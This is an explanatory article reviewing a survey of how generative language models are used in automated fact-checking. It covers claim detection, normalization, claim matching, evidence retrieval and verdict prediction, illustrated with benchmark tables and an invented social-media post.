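# Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking: the survey by Ivan Vykopal and colleagues

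## What the survey covers and how its authors selected the papers

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to help decide whether a statement is true. Researchers began building datasets for it in the early 2010s, and for years the software mostly labelled text, for example as worth checking or as false. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next, widened the range of tasks because they can write. They can turn a rambling post into a checkable claim, draft a search query, or explain a verdict. Ivan Vykopal, Matúš Pikuliak, Simon Ostermann and Marián Šimko have surveyed how researchers use these generative models in fact-checking. They first posted the survey in July 2024 and have since rewritten it.

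The survey's four authors start from the problem that false claims spread online in greater numbers than professional fact-checkers can handle by hand. They think earlier surveys left a gap, because some described fact-checking systems from before generative models and others dealt with the accuracy of what language models themselves write.

Vykopal, Pikuliak and Šimko work at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava, and Ostermann at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They also do the kind of research that they review. With two others, they tested how well seven LLMs recognise claims in 20 languages that someone has already checked, in *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*. Vykopal and Pikuliak also worked with a different team on *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), which found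 that LLMs can write convincing news articles in support of dangerous disinformation narratives. The survey's current text cites at least four papers by one or more of its own authors. That is ordinary in a small field, but most of these papers concern languages other than English, so the survey's review of that subject is partly a review of its authors' own work.

### The four tasks and the basic techniques

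The survey covers fact-checking tasks in roughly the order that a fact-checking desk does them. Claim detection means finding statements that can be verified and are worth verifying. Claim matching, which the authors call previously fact-checked claim retrieval, means finding existing fact-checks that cover a claim. Evidence retrieval means finding and ranking documents or sentences that support or refute the claim. Verdict prediction, which the authors call fact verification, means labelling the claim, for example as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

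If someone posts an angry paragraph about crime that says the murder rate rose by 26 percent from 2019 to 2020, claim detection picks out that claim from the rest of the post. Claim matching then searches fact-checking organisations' archives for an article on the same figure. If it finds one, the remaining steps may be unnecessary. Otherwise, evidence retrieval fetches the crime statistics and verdict prediction compares them with the claim.

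The survey's current text puts fake news detection, which means judging a whole article, under the same heading as verdict prediction. The two tasks differ more than the shared heading implies, because many fake news datasets label each article only as true or false and include no evidence. A model can therefore score well on them by picking up on style.

Four techniques recur in all of these tasks. Prompting means giving a model instructions without retraining it. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Fine-tuning trains the model further on labelled examples of the task, which somebody has to produce. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves documents and gives them to the model, so that the answer can draw on them as well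 as on what the model learned in training. RAG appeals to fact-checkers because a model's own knowledge stops at some date and because models hallucinate, meaning they produce statements that are false or unsupported by the evidence. Researchers often combine techniques, for instance by giving a fine-tuned model retrieved documents and a few worked examples.

### Three versions and two ways of sorting

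A reader who meets the survey through a citation may be looking at any of three texts.

| Version | Date | Papers | Selection | Sorting of methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | July 2024 | 70 | Keyword search, closed in February 2024 | By form of output |
| 2024 version | 30 October 2024 | 69 | The same search, in the ACL Anthology, arXiv and Google Scholar | By form of output: structured, unstructured, synthetic data |
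| Current version | Online by June 2026 | 199 | PRISMA procedure with two databases, competition papers, citation tracing, an LLM filter and manual screening | By role of the model: generating data, predicting, evaluating |

The exact date of the rewrite is uncertain, but it was finished between late 2025 and June 2026, since its reference list includes the published proceedings of EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference held that November. There is no confirmed journal publication.

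In the 2024 version, Vykopal and colleagues sort methods by the model's output. Structured output is an answer in a fixed form, such as a label or a score. Unstructured output is free text, such as an explanation. The third group is synthetic data, meaning artificial examples for training other systems. It fits awkwardly with the other two, since an invented claim is also free text and differs only in its purpose.

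The current version is organised by what the model is used for. A model can generate data, either by varying the examples in an existing dataset or by producing a new one. It can predict, which covers all four tasks above. Or it can evaluate, which means grading the output of another system. The prediction category keeps the old division between structured and unstructured outputs. Structured outputs include labels, scores, rankings and marked passages within a text. Unstructured outputs include rewritten claims, questions, search queries, summaries and explanations, along with a few uses that fit nowhere else. A separate chapter covers systems that chain several steps, either in a fixed order or under the control of LLM "agents" that choose the next step.

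Predicting and evaluating overlap. A tool that checks a chatbot's answer typically extracts the claims in it, retrieves evidence and gives each claim a verdict, just as in fact-checking. The authors separate the two by purpose. A predictor gives the verdict on a claim, while an evaluator afterwards measures how reliable a generated text is. Some methods serve both purposes. For example, researchers have applied the claim-splitting component of several evaluation tools, including FActScore, to ordinary claims.

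This change of scheme also affects the number of papers. In 2024 the authors excluded papers about checking a language model's own output, but the current version includes some of that work under evaluation. The increase from 69 papers to 199 therefore reflects a wider scope and a different search as well as growth in the field, so it does not measure the field's growth rate.

### Finding and filtering the papers

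For the 2024 version, the authors used 18 search terms, most of them task names from earlier surveys. They needed that many because the field has no standard vocabulary. Verdict prediction, for example, is also called fact verification, claim verification and factuality prediction, and it overlaps with rumour verification. They then removed papers that were not directly related to fact-checking, papers about checking LLM output, and papers that did not use generative LLMs for the task.

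The current procedure is more formal and follows PRISMA, a reporting standard from medical research under which reviewers document how many papers they found, how many they excluded at each stage, and why. Vykopal and colleagues ran keyword searches in the ACL Anthology, the open archive of computational linguistics, and in the ACM Digital Library, which covers computing more broadly. They added papers from CheckThat!, a recurring competition in which teams build systems for the same fact-checking tasks on the same data, and traced citations to find more. They filtered the results with Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight LLM from Alibaba, then screened the remaining papers by hand.

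This method is more robust than the 2024 search, though each step biases the sample slightly. CheckThat! teams write about the tasks the organisers set that year, so the number of papers on a task partly reflects the competition's programme. In 2025, for example, the tasks included rewriting noisy posts as clean claims and checking numerical claims, and many of the papers the survey cites on those two problems are competition entries. Both databases focus on computing, so research on how newsrooms use these tools is probably underrepresented.

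The LLM filter, Qwen, may also have rejected relevant papers. Manual screening catches irrelevant papers that Qwen accepted, but it cannot recover relevant ones that Qwen rejected unless someone also reads the rejected papers. Much of the survey concerns the unreliability of LLM judgements, but sorting papers by topic is easier than deciding whether a claim is true. The filter's errors would have to be large and skewed towards certain kinds of paper to change the survey's overall picture of the field.

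The survey has two important exclusions. It covers only text, so it leaves out fact-checking of images, video and audio, which make up much of what circulates on social media. It also leaves out encoder-only models such as BERT, which convert text into numbers for a classifier and don't generate text. It does include encoder-decoder models such as T5, which read a text and then write one. The second exclusion follows from the survey's subject, but it limits what the survey can tell a fact-checking organisation. Encoder-only models are generally small and cheap to run, so an organisation might want to know whether it needs a generative model. The survey can help answer that only where a study of generative models also tested an encoder-only model as a baseline.

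### What the counts measure

Of the 69 papers in the 2024 version, 53 deal with verdict prediction, 13 with evidence retrieval, 11 with claim detection and 5 with claim matching. These figures add up to 82 because a paper counts once for each task it addresses. For example, a paper about a system that retrieves evidence and then labels the claim counts under both evidence retrieval and verdict prediction.

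More than three quarters of the papers concern verdict prediction, the last step and the one that looks most like replacing the fact-checker's judgement. Claim matching has by far the fewest papers, although it may be the easiest task to justify to a working fact-checker. As Vykopal and colleagues point out in their study of multilingual matching, fact-checkers often repeat work that someone in another country or language has already done. One plausible reason for the imbalance is that verdict prediction has dozens of public labelled datasets, so a researcher can test a new model in an afternoon.

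A survey of this design is good for tallies like these, which show what researchers have tried, how often, and what few have studied. In 2024 Vykopal and colleagues counted 33 uses of fine-tuning and only five papers that drew on external sources of knowledge. In the current version, researchers who ask a model for a numerical score instead of a label mostly use zero-shot prompting (nine cases, against two of fine-tuning and one of few-shot prompting). English dominates the research covered in both versions.

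Determining which method works best would require pooling the papers' results, as a medical meta-analysis does when it converts the findings of many trials to one scale and averages them. The survey does not attempt this, and differences between the datasets would make it difficult. The verification datasets in the current version range from about a hundred examples to 2.2 million. Some supply evidence from Wikipedia, others from scientific journals or fact-checking websites, and others supply none. The number of possible labels ranges from two to eight. Random guessing on a balanced dataset is right half the time with two labels and about one time in six with six, so an accuracy of 60 percent is poor in the first case and respectable in the second.

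The survey's general statements about performance are therefore worth checking against the evidence behind them. For example, the current version states that fine-tuned models typically outperform prompted ones in specialised fields and in languages with little training data, but it cites only one study, from 2023. The statement may well be right, but one study is not much support for "typically", and models have changed a great deal since. A technique's popularity is also weak evidence of its quality. Zero-shot prompting needs no training data and almost no preparation, so it would be common even if it worked badly.

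### Two lists of open problems

Both the 2024 version and the current one close with a list of what remains to be done. In 2024 the authors named four directions: the use of external knowledge, multilingual fact-checking, fact-checking in real time, and interactive fact-checking. The current list has six challenges:

- hallucination and faithfulness to the evidence
- multilingual and cross-lingual fact-checking
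- agentic and multi-agent systems
- sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and unstable reasoning
- external knowledge and reasoning about time
- evaluation

Hallucination is the first item in the second list. It is not an item in the first list, though the 2024 text mentions it as a reason to use RAG. External knowledge and multilingual work appear in both. Real-time and interactive fact-checking are no longer headings, but probably not because anyone has solved them. The emphasis has moved from products the authors hoped to see to faults in the systems researchers later built.

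### Neighbouring surveys

*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2022), by Zhijiang Guo, Michael Schlichtkrull and Andreas Vlachos, is the standard earlier reference. It covers the process from detecting a claim to justifying a verdict and remains useful for definitions, but it came out before ChatGPT, and most of the systems it describes are the older kind that assign labels.

The most similar survey is *Claim Verification in the Age of Large Language Models* by Dmonte, Oruche and colleagues (2026), which describes how LLM-based systems retrieve evidence and how researchers prompt and fine-tune the models. They first posted it in August 2024, a month after Vykopal and colleagues posted theirs, and published it in July 2026 at a workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. Its scope is narrower because it concentrates on verification and lists only English datasets,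 whereas the current version of the Vykopal survey has separate sections on claim matching and other languages.

In *Hallucination to truth*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues review how to tell whether text produced by an LLM is accurate. They examine hallucination, the limits of the available datasets and the reliability of the metrics. Vykopal and colleagues left such work out of their survey in 2024, but evaluation is now one of its three main branches, so the two reviews overlap.

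The current version includes a table comparing the survey with earlier ones. The four authors chose the criteria and filled in the entries, so the comparison reflects their own judgement.

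## Finding claims and matching them to earlier fact-checks

In full, the angry post about the murder rate might read like this invented example:

> So NOBODY is going to talk about this?? Murder rate in this country up 26% from 2019 to 2020, right after they cut police budgets. Coincidence? I don't think so. Share before they delete it!!

Vykopal and colleagues describe five ways in which researchers use LLMs for claim detection, and each produces something different from the same text.

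| Approach | Output for the invented post |
|---|---|
| Classification | Worth checking: yes |
| Span detection | "Murder rate in this country up 26% from 2019 to 2020" |
| Normalization | The national murder rate rose by 26 percent from 2019 to 2020. |
| Decomposition | (1) The national murder rate rose by 26 percent from 2019 to 2020. (2) Police budgets fell shortly before the rise. (3) The budget cuts caused the rise. |
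| Question generation | Did the national murder rate rise by 26 percent from 2019 to 2020? |

Classification is the most common choice. In seven of the 11 claim-detection papers in the 2024 version, the model answers only yes or no. Labels are quick to produce and easy to score, so classification suits a newsroom that has to sort thousands of posts a day. But a "yes" for this post doesn't show which of its statements needs checking. LLMs also mistake sarcasm and rhetorical questions for factual claims. The post's "Coincidence?" is hard to classify because it asserts nothing but implies that budget cuts caused murders.

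Span detection marks the words that state the claim. It preserves the author's wording, which matters if the fact-check will quote the post, but it also leaves vague phrases such as "this country" unclear. Models also cut spans too short or run two statements together, and some paraphrase the text instead of copying it.

A yes/no question spells out what the evidence has to settle, which helps with the later search. But the question may have a false premise. "Why did the budget cuts push up the murder rate?" assumes that the cuts did push it up, which is the part of the post that most needs checking. Some researchers try to prevent this by including both good and bad questions about the same claim in the prompt.

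### Rewriting a post as one claim

In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2023) introduced claim normalization, the task of restating a post's central claim in a short form that a fact-checker could verify without seeing the post. An ordinary summary covers a text's main points whether or not anyone can check them.

For training and testing, they built CLAN, a set of 6,388 English posts, each paired with the claim as professional fact-checkers had worded it. They didn't have to hire annotators, and the target claims reflect what fact-checkers really write. However, these claims don't always match what the posts say. One post describes research that linked raised aluminium levels to Alzheimer's disease, and the matching claim is "Cooking in Aluminum foil causes Alzheimer's Disease." Another post attacks a group for saying that root canals cause cancer. Its normalized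 claim is that root canals cause cancer, which is the right claim to check but the opposite of what the poster believes.

Their method used GPT-3, which is now several generations old. The prompt contained worked examples and asked the model to first find the central claim, then decide whether anyone could verify it, and then consider how likely it was to be false and whether it was worth checking. This scored about two to three points higher on measures of meaning than ordinary prompts with the same examples. Smaller models fine-tuned on CLAN did well on word overlap but worse on meaning.

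Normalization can also add details that weren't in the original post. For example, a model might write "the US murder rate" when the murder post didn't name a country. If the post was about another country, every later step will check the wrong claim.

The same three researchers extended the task to 20 languages for the 2025 CheckThat! competition, which 18 teams entered (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization*). Thirteen languages had training data, from 102 examples in Tamil to 11,374 in English. The other seven had only test data. The organisers scored entries with METEOR, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the wording of a system's claim matches the fact-checker's.

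One team, dfkinit2b, came first in all seven languages without training data. The baseline in the table is mT5-large, an older multilingual model.

| Language | dfkinit2b | Runner-up | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Bengali | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Romanian | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Greek | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Czech | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Dutch | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
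| Korean | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

These scores are useful for comparing teams within a language but are a poor measure of how good the claims are. LLMs generally handle Dutch better than Telugu, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.53 probably reflects how closely fact-checkers in each language stick to the wording of the post. In one example from the competition data, the post reads "A 40-ton truck lifted by 2,000 drones", and the reference claim is "Thousands of drones lift a truck." A system that kept the exact figures would lose points even though its claim was more precise.

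The winning team included Vykopal and Ostermann, two of the survey's authors. Anikina, Vykopal and colleagues (2025), in *dfkinit2b at CheckThat! 2025*, produced several candidate claims for each post by prompting and fine-tuning different models. Their system converts each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then averages the embeddings e₁ to eₙ, giving c = (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n, and keeps the candidate nearest to c. If four candidates for the murder post gave the 26 percent rise and a fifth was about police budgets, the fifth would lie far from the average and would not be chosen. The method needs no labelled data, so it works in any language that the embedding model covers. Its weakness is that an error shared by most candidates, such as the wrong country, moves the average towards that error.

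The ensemble also needs a lot of computing power. Each candidate requires its own model run, so five candidates take about five times as much computation as one from the same model, and the team's experiments involved LLMs of up to 405 billion parameters. Vykopal and colleagues acknowledge in the survey that the ensemble uses computing resources inefficiently, but they are too generous in crediting it with the best scores across languages. In the 13 languages with training data, dfkinit2b came first in six. Even among the team's own methods, the ensemble did best in only six of the 13, while fine-tuning did best in four and few-shot prompting in three.

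The DS@GT team won the other seven with a simpler system, described in *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025). The system found the three most similar posts in the training and development data and gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, as worked examples. It then combined the model's answer with the claim attached to the closest match. This works well when the same claim has appeared before, and Anikina and colleagues found substantial overlap between the training and development data in some languages. When there was no training data to search in the target language, DS@GT finished between third and fifth.

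### How finely to split a claim

Reducing the murder post to a single normalized claim leaves out much of what it says. Decomposition keeps the budget cuts and the causal link as separate claims, so a fact-checker can report that the figure is right but the explanation is unsupported. It is hard to decide when to stop splitting a post into smaller claims.

Under-splitting would leave "The murder rate rose by 26 percent because police budgets fell" as one claim. If the figure is correct and the budgets never fell, neither "true" nor "false" fits. Over-splitting might produce these four:

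- The country had a murder rate in 2019.
- The country had a murder rate in 2020.
- The murder rate rose.
- The rise was 26 percent.

The first two claims are trivial, and the last no longer specifies what rose or when. If the real increase was 5 percent, three of the four would still be true, and a system that averaged the verdicts would rate the post 75 percent accurate.

Splitting a claim into more pieces also creates more chances for error. If a system labels each piece correctly 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will label three pieces all correctly 73 percent of the time, and six pieces only 53 percent of the time. Splitting helps when the smaller claims are so much easier to check that they make up for this.

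In work summarised by Vykopal and colleagues, Hu and colleagues compared how different ways of splitting claims affect later verification. They found that splitting too much can remove context a claim needs, while splitting too little can hide how one fact depends on another. Their remedy is a second LLM that checks for omitted claims and excessive splitting, and suggests corrections before verification starts.

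People don't agree on the right number of claims either. For *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak*, Makaiová, Fajčík and Jarolím (2025) had two annotators extract the claims from each of 120 comments under news articles. The comments contained about three claims on average, and the annotators' counts differed by about two, although one annotator had misunderstood part of the task. One of the researchers annotated 60 other comments, and all the models extracted too many claims from these. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.65 too many and GPT-4o mini 0.43.

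The researchers then told the models how many claims to find. Another LLM rated how similar the extracted claims were to the human ones on a scale of 0 to 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.7's score rose from 41 to 67. Part of that gain is automatic, because the scoring penalises surplus claims. GPT-4o mini had the highest score before the models were told the number and the lowest afterwards, which suggests that it had scored well mainly by extracting few claims.

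### Searching for an existing fact-check

The next step is claim matching. Archives of fact-checks are too large for an LLM to compare the claim with every entry. MultiClaim, the main multilingual dataset for this task, contains 28,000 social media posts in 27 languages and 206,000 fact-checks in 39 languages, so an exhaustive search would take 206,000 comparisons for each post.

Systems therefore work in two stages. First, a search method that needs little computation finds candidates by matching words or comparing embeddings. An LLM then compares each candidate with the post and either filters out the irrelevant ones or reorders the list by relevance. In *CAISA at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025), for example, embedding models select and rank 500 fact-checks, and Meta's LLaMA then assesses their relevance. Some researchers frame the second stage as textual entailment, in which the model labels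 whether one claim implies the other, contradicts it or does neither.

Normalization helps with the first stage because long Facebook posts are hard to search with. Their embeddings mix the claim with the rest of the text, and phrases like "Share before they delete it!!" match thousands of unrelated posts.

The precision of such a system is the share of its results that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all relevant items that it returns. In an invented example, an archive holds five fact-checks relevant to the murder post. The search stage returns ten candidates, including four of the five. The LLM keeps five candidates, of which three are relevant. Its precision is 3/5, or 60 percent, and its recall is 3/4, or 75 percent, because it received four relevant candidates. The recall of the whole system is lower, at 3/5, because the search never passed the fifth relevant fact-check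 to the LLM.

F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. The same calculation for the irrelevant candidates gives 0.73. Macro F1 is the average of the two scores, 0.70. Researchers use it when irrelevant candidates far outnumber relevant ones, because a model that rejected every candidate would still score high on accuracy.

### Seven models and 16,000 pairs

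Vykopal and colleagues published the most detailed test of the filtering stage in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. The links in MultiClaim come from professional fact-checkers, who list only a few of the posts that each article covers, so an unlinked pair may still be a good match. The researchers therefore labelled a new dataset, AMC-16K, by hand.

For each of 20 languages, they took 40 posts and retrieved the ten most similar fact-checks in the same language, which gave 8,000 pairs. Another 8,000 pairs match a post in one language with a fact-check in another, such as Slovak with English. Six team members marked a pair as relevant if the post implied the claim that the fact-check examined and the fact-check could help verify the post. Only 16 percent of the pairs were relevant. Agreement between annotators was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the models' apparent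 errors are probably cases on which people would disagree.

Vykopal and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with five prompts:

- a bare question (zero-shot)
- the question with a description of the task
- the description with ten worked examples, five relevant and five irrelevant (few-shot)
- chain-of-thought
- an instruction to translate both texts into English before answering (cross-lingual-thought)

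They also ran the first four on English translations from Google Translate. The table gives each model's best macro F1, multiplied by 100. Labelling every pair irrelevant would score 46.

| Model | Original languages | Best prompt | English translation | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ 104B | 82.0 | Description | 79.3 | Description |
| Mistral Large 123B | 81.9 | Few-shot | 80.3 | Few-shot |
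| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.3 | Few-shot | 80.3 | Few-shot |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6 | Chain-of-thought | 79.2 | Description |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.6 | Cross-lingual-thought | 77.1 | Few-shot |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.8 | Description | 74.4 | Description |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7 | Chain-of-thought | 70.6 | Chain-of-thought |

With a suitable prompt, Qwen2.5 7B came within four points of models more than ten times its size, which matters to an organisation that pays for its own computing. Good models did badly when the prompt didn't suit them. Command R+ fell from 82 to 62 when prompted to reason step by step, and Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly below the 46-point baseline with few-shot prompting. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models can do at least this well.

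Macro F1 also doesn't show the trade-off between missing relevant pairs and keeping irrelevant ones, which a fact-checking desk would want to decide for itself. Out of 1,000 pairs like those in AMC-16K, about 160 are relevant. Mistral Large with few-shot prompting would keep about 130 of them, plus 76 irrelevant ones, while Qwen2.5 72B with a task description would keep about 157, plus 302 irrelevant ones. Qwen's macro F1 is only 64, but a desk that would rather skim extra articles than repeat an old investigation might prefer it.

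Results were weakest in Czech, Slovak, Polish, Hungarian and Burmese. Models mostly did better in English and other languages with plenty of training text. A non-Latin script did not always lower scores, and Mistral Large did well in Arabic. Scores fell by about 4.5 points on average when the post and the fact-check were in different languages. The differences between languages persisted after the researchers translated everything into English, so some test sets must be harder than others. A few also contain hardly any relevant pairs. Only two of the 400 pairs of Burmese posts and Malay fact-checks were relevant, which is too few to measure performance.

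Translation into English helped the Llama models most. With few-shot prompting, Llama 3.1 70B gained 16 points in both the same-language and cross-language tests. Command R+, trained on 23 languages, did better on the original texts at its best setting. Translation is therefore a sensible default for models with weak language coverage, but worth testing first for models with strong coverage.

The researchers read 420 wrong answers in which the model had written out its reasoning. In about 65 percent, the model had assumed that two texts on the same topic made the same claim. One post said that only nine of 75 vaccinated residents in a retirement home were still alive. Llama 3.1 70B matched it to a fact-check about the share of hospital patients who were vaccinated, even though it had written in its reasoning that one text was about deaths and the other about hospital admissions. A model could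 make the same mistake by matching the murder post to a fact-check of a different claim about crime and police budgets.

### Training data written by LLMs

Hand-labelling 16,000 pairs is slow, and many languages have no labelled data, so researchers increasingly have LLMs write the examples. A model can paraphrase or translate existing posts, or rewrite a formal sentence as a social media post. It can also make small edits that reverse the meaning, such as changing "rose by 26 percent" to "fell by 26 percent", so that a system trained on the examples can't rely on shared words alone. For claim matching, Choi and Ferrara generated texts from existing fact-checks and used them to fine-tune models that label entailment.

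Synthetic posts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than real ones, which can mislead a detector. Vykopal and colleagues warn about this problem when researchers already have enough check-worthy posts and use an LLM to write only the posts that are not worth checking. The detector may then learn to tell human writing from machine writing, since that separates the two groups just as well. It would score highly on test data made in the same way, but in use it would flag a human-written post about someone's lunch and miss a machine-written falsehood about the murder rate.

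Many teams filter synthetic examples, remove duplicates and inspect a sample by hand. Those checks catch bad examples, but they can miss this difference between the two groups, which can remain even if every example is good. Having the LLM write examples for both groups removes the easy clue, and testing only on posts that people wrote would show whether the detector had learned it anyway.

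## Retrieving evidence and predicting a verdict

If no archive holds a fact-check of the murder claim, the system has to find evidence itself. It starts from the normalized claim, "The national murder rate rose by 26 percent from 2019 to 2020."

### From a claim to a few sentences of evidence

An LLM can turn the claim into search terms such as "homicide rate 2019 2020 official statistics". Vykopal and colleagues report that searching with several queries for one claim can find more than searching with one, but a generated query may omit a key name or add a false detail. A query containing "up 26 percent" will probably favour pages that repeat the figure, whether or not it is right. Some systems search again when the first document mentions a person or event that needs explaining.

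The search returns more documents than a model can usefully read, so a ranking model sorts them. In one method, researchers fine-tune a model to complete a prompt that contains the claim, one document and the word "Relevant:". The next word should be "true" or "false", and the document's score is the probability of "true" relative to "false":

score = P(true) / (P(true) + P(false))

Suppose that, given a table of national crime statistics, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "true" and 0.15 to "false", with the rest spread over other words. The table scores 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. For an article about police budgets, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.30, so the article scores 0.10/(0.10 + 0.30) = 0.25 and ranks below the table. "True" here means only that the document is relevant. A table showing that murders rose by 5 percent should score just as high, because it would also settle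 the question.

Next, a model selects the relevant sentences. Some researchers ask it for sentence numbers instead of text, which makes it harder for the model to invent evidence.

None of these steps checks whether a source is reliable. A blog that repeats the 26 percent figure may be as relevant as the police's own statistics. Vykopal and colleagues point out that many systems assume they can search a trustworthy collection of documents, which may not exist for new topics or for languages with few resources.

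Retrieval often fails even when good evidence exists. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, ran the same systems on four benchmarks. On SciFact, which pairs expert-written claims with 5,183 scientific abstracts, the best system found 73 percent of the relevant abstracts in its top five results. TF-IDF, an old method that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, found 22 percent. On ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with 394,269 abstracts, no system found more than 12 percent. A post that begins "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" shares few words with a scientific abstract on the subject.

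### Choosing labels and prompts

Much of the survey's advice on prompting comes from papers published in 2023 and 2024, when GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were current. Newer models need fewer instructions, so the advice is worth checking against later tests.

A system's designers first have to decide how many labels to use. Vykopal and colleagues consider fixed labels easy to score but too crude for ambiguous claims. Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*, tested Llama 3 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 17,856 claims from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. They merged the site's ratings into sets of five, three and two labels, and found that the models had trouble with the finer distinctions. Always choosing the most common label would be right 29 percent of the time with five labels, 47 percent with three and 53 percent with two.

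Merging labels makes the task easier but the verdicts less useful. In the two-label version, "half true" became "mostly true". A post that gives the right murder figure and an unsupported explanation might well deserve "half true", but this system could only choose between "mostly true" and "mostly false".

According to the survey, well-chosen worked examples improve accuracy and consistency, though results also depend on their number and order. When Sahitaj and colleagues gave Llama models one example per label, the smaller models did about as well as small fine-tuned classifiers, and the larger ones did better. But in the claim-matching tests, worked examples helped some models and hurt others, so developers have to test examples on the model they plan to use.

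Chain-of-thought prompting has similarly mixed results. Vykopal and colleagues find it helpful for claims that combine several facts, but it takes more computation and can produce a coherent argument from false premises. Usmanova and colleagues tried it on 50 examples before their main experiment. It improved scores on SciFact and on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from fact-checking sites, but gave no consistent gain on ClimateFEVER, which checks climate claims against Wikipedia.

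A model writes one word after another, so an explanation that follows the label can't change it. Vykopal and colleagues recommend putting the explanation first, since a model that gives the label first may simply justify it. Sahitaj and colleagues asked for reasoning, then a label, then a short explanation for readers. They also cite earlier work in which producing the label and explanation jointly beat explaining first, so the best order isn't settled. The order probably matters less for newer models that reason before they answer.

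### Fine-tuned and prompted models on four benchmarks

Usmanova and colleagues ran a broader test of the survey's statement that fine-tuned models typically perform better in specialised fields. The table shows accuracy in percent. Longformer is a small encoder-only model, and AIC CTU and SANCTUARY came first and second in the 2025 AVeriTeC competition.

| System | Uses evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
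|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) with a simple classifier | No | 55.2 | 42.7 | 60.2 | 39.6 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | No | 57.5 | 46.1 | 61.8 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | No | 64.0 | 47.0 | 53.9 | 24.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, zero-shot | Yes | 70.8 | 47.3 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 70.9 | 70.2 | 37.0 | 44.6 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 60.6 | 56.6 | 39.7 | 45.2 |

The fine-tuned model wins on ClimateCheck but loses clearly on AVeriTeC and SciFact, so the survey's "typically" is too strong. Even the win is weak evidence of fact-checking ability, because Longformer received only the claims and must have learned which wordings tend to go with which labels. A classifier based on word counts did almost as well.

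No system was reliable across all four benchmarks. SANCTUARY's accuracy fell from 70 percent on SciFact to 37 percent on ClimateCheck, which supports the survey's warning that models struggle with claims unlike those they were trained on. Small gaps in the table mean little, however, because two Claude models reviewed 40 of the errors for the researchers and judged the benchmark's label wrong or debatable in 38 percent of them.

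### Putting the evidence in the prompt

The 2024 version of the survey counted 13 papers on evidence retrieval but only five that used external knowledge, which makes RAG look rare. The figure of five understates how many papers used outside evidence, because the survey classified each paper by its most prominent technique. A paper that fine-tuned a model to rank Wikipedia sentences, for example, could count as fine-tuning, even though Wikipedia is an external source.

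A system can check the claim against each document separately and combine the verdicts, or it can put all the documents in one prompt. The survey finds that one prompt generally works better. Separate checks can fail on the murder claim, for example, because if one document gives the rate for 2019 and another gives the rate for 2020, neither supports the claim alone.

The drawback is a longer prompt. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, measured the effect of prompt length with five open-weight models and three datasets. They took evidence that human annotators had selected, surrounded it with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, and placed it at 11 positions. The prompts ranged from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the models on FEVEROUS,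 a set of claims about Wikipedia content. The ranges give the worst and best results across four prompt lengths.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 62 | 64 |
| Claim and evidence, no filler | 82 | 82 |
| Evidence at the start | 69–75 | 80–84 |
| Evidence in the middle | 52–63 | 76–83 |
| Evidence at the end | 67–76 | 70–81 |

When the evidence was in the middle of a long prompt, the smaller model could do worse than with no evidence at all, which supports the survey's warning that models overlook material there. The larger and newer model's performance dropped much less. However, passages about llamas are easy to ignore, and passages about murder rates in other years would probably distract both models more.

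In practice, retrieval can also return useless or misleading documents. When Usmanova and colleagues replaced retrieved documents with human-selected evidence, the accuracy of two Llama models rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. They concluded that retrieval is the main bottleneck, which fits most of their results. But on ClimateCheck, even this gain would leave both models less accurate than they were when given only the claim.

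They then gave Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, small samples from two benchmarks.

| Input | AVeriTeC, correct of 63 | ClimateCheck, correct of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 51 | 38 |
| Claim and retrieved passages | 24 | 33 |
| Claim and human-selected evidence | 55 | 39 |

On AVeriTeC, retrieval cut the number of correct answers by more than half, but the retrieved passages may have misled the model less often than this drop suggests. AVeriTeC's claims come from published fact-checks, so Claude may have learned some of the verdicts in training, which would inflate its score when given only the claim. The benchmark also has a label for insufficient evidence. A model that chooses this label after reading useless passages has answered sensibly, but the answer is usually marked wrong.

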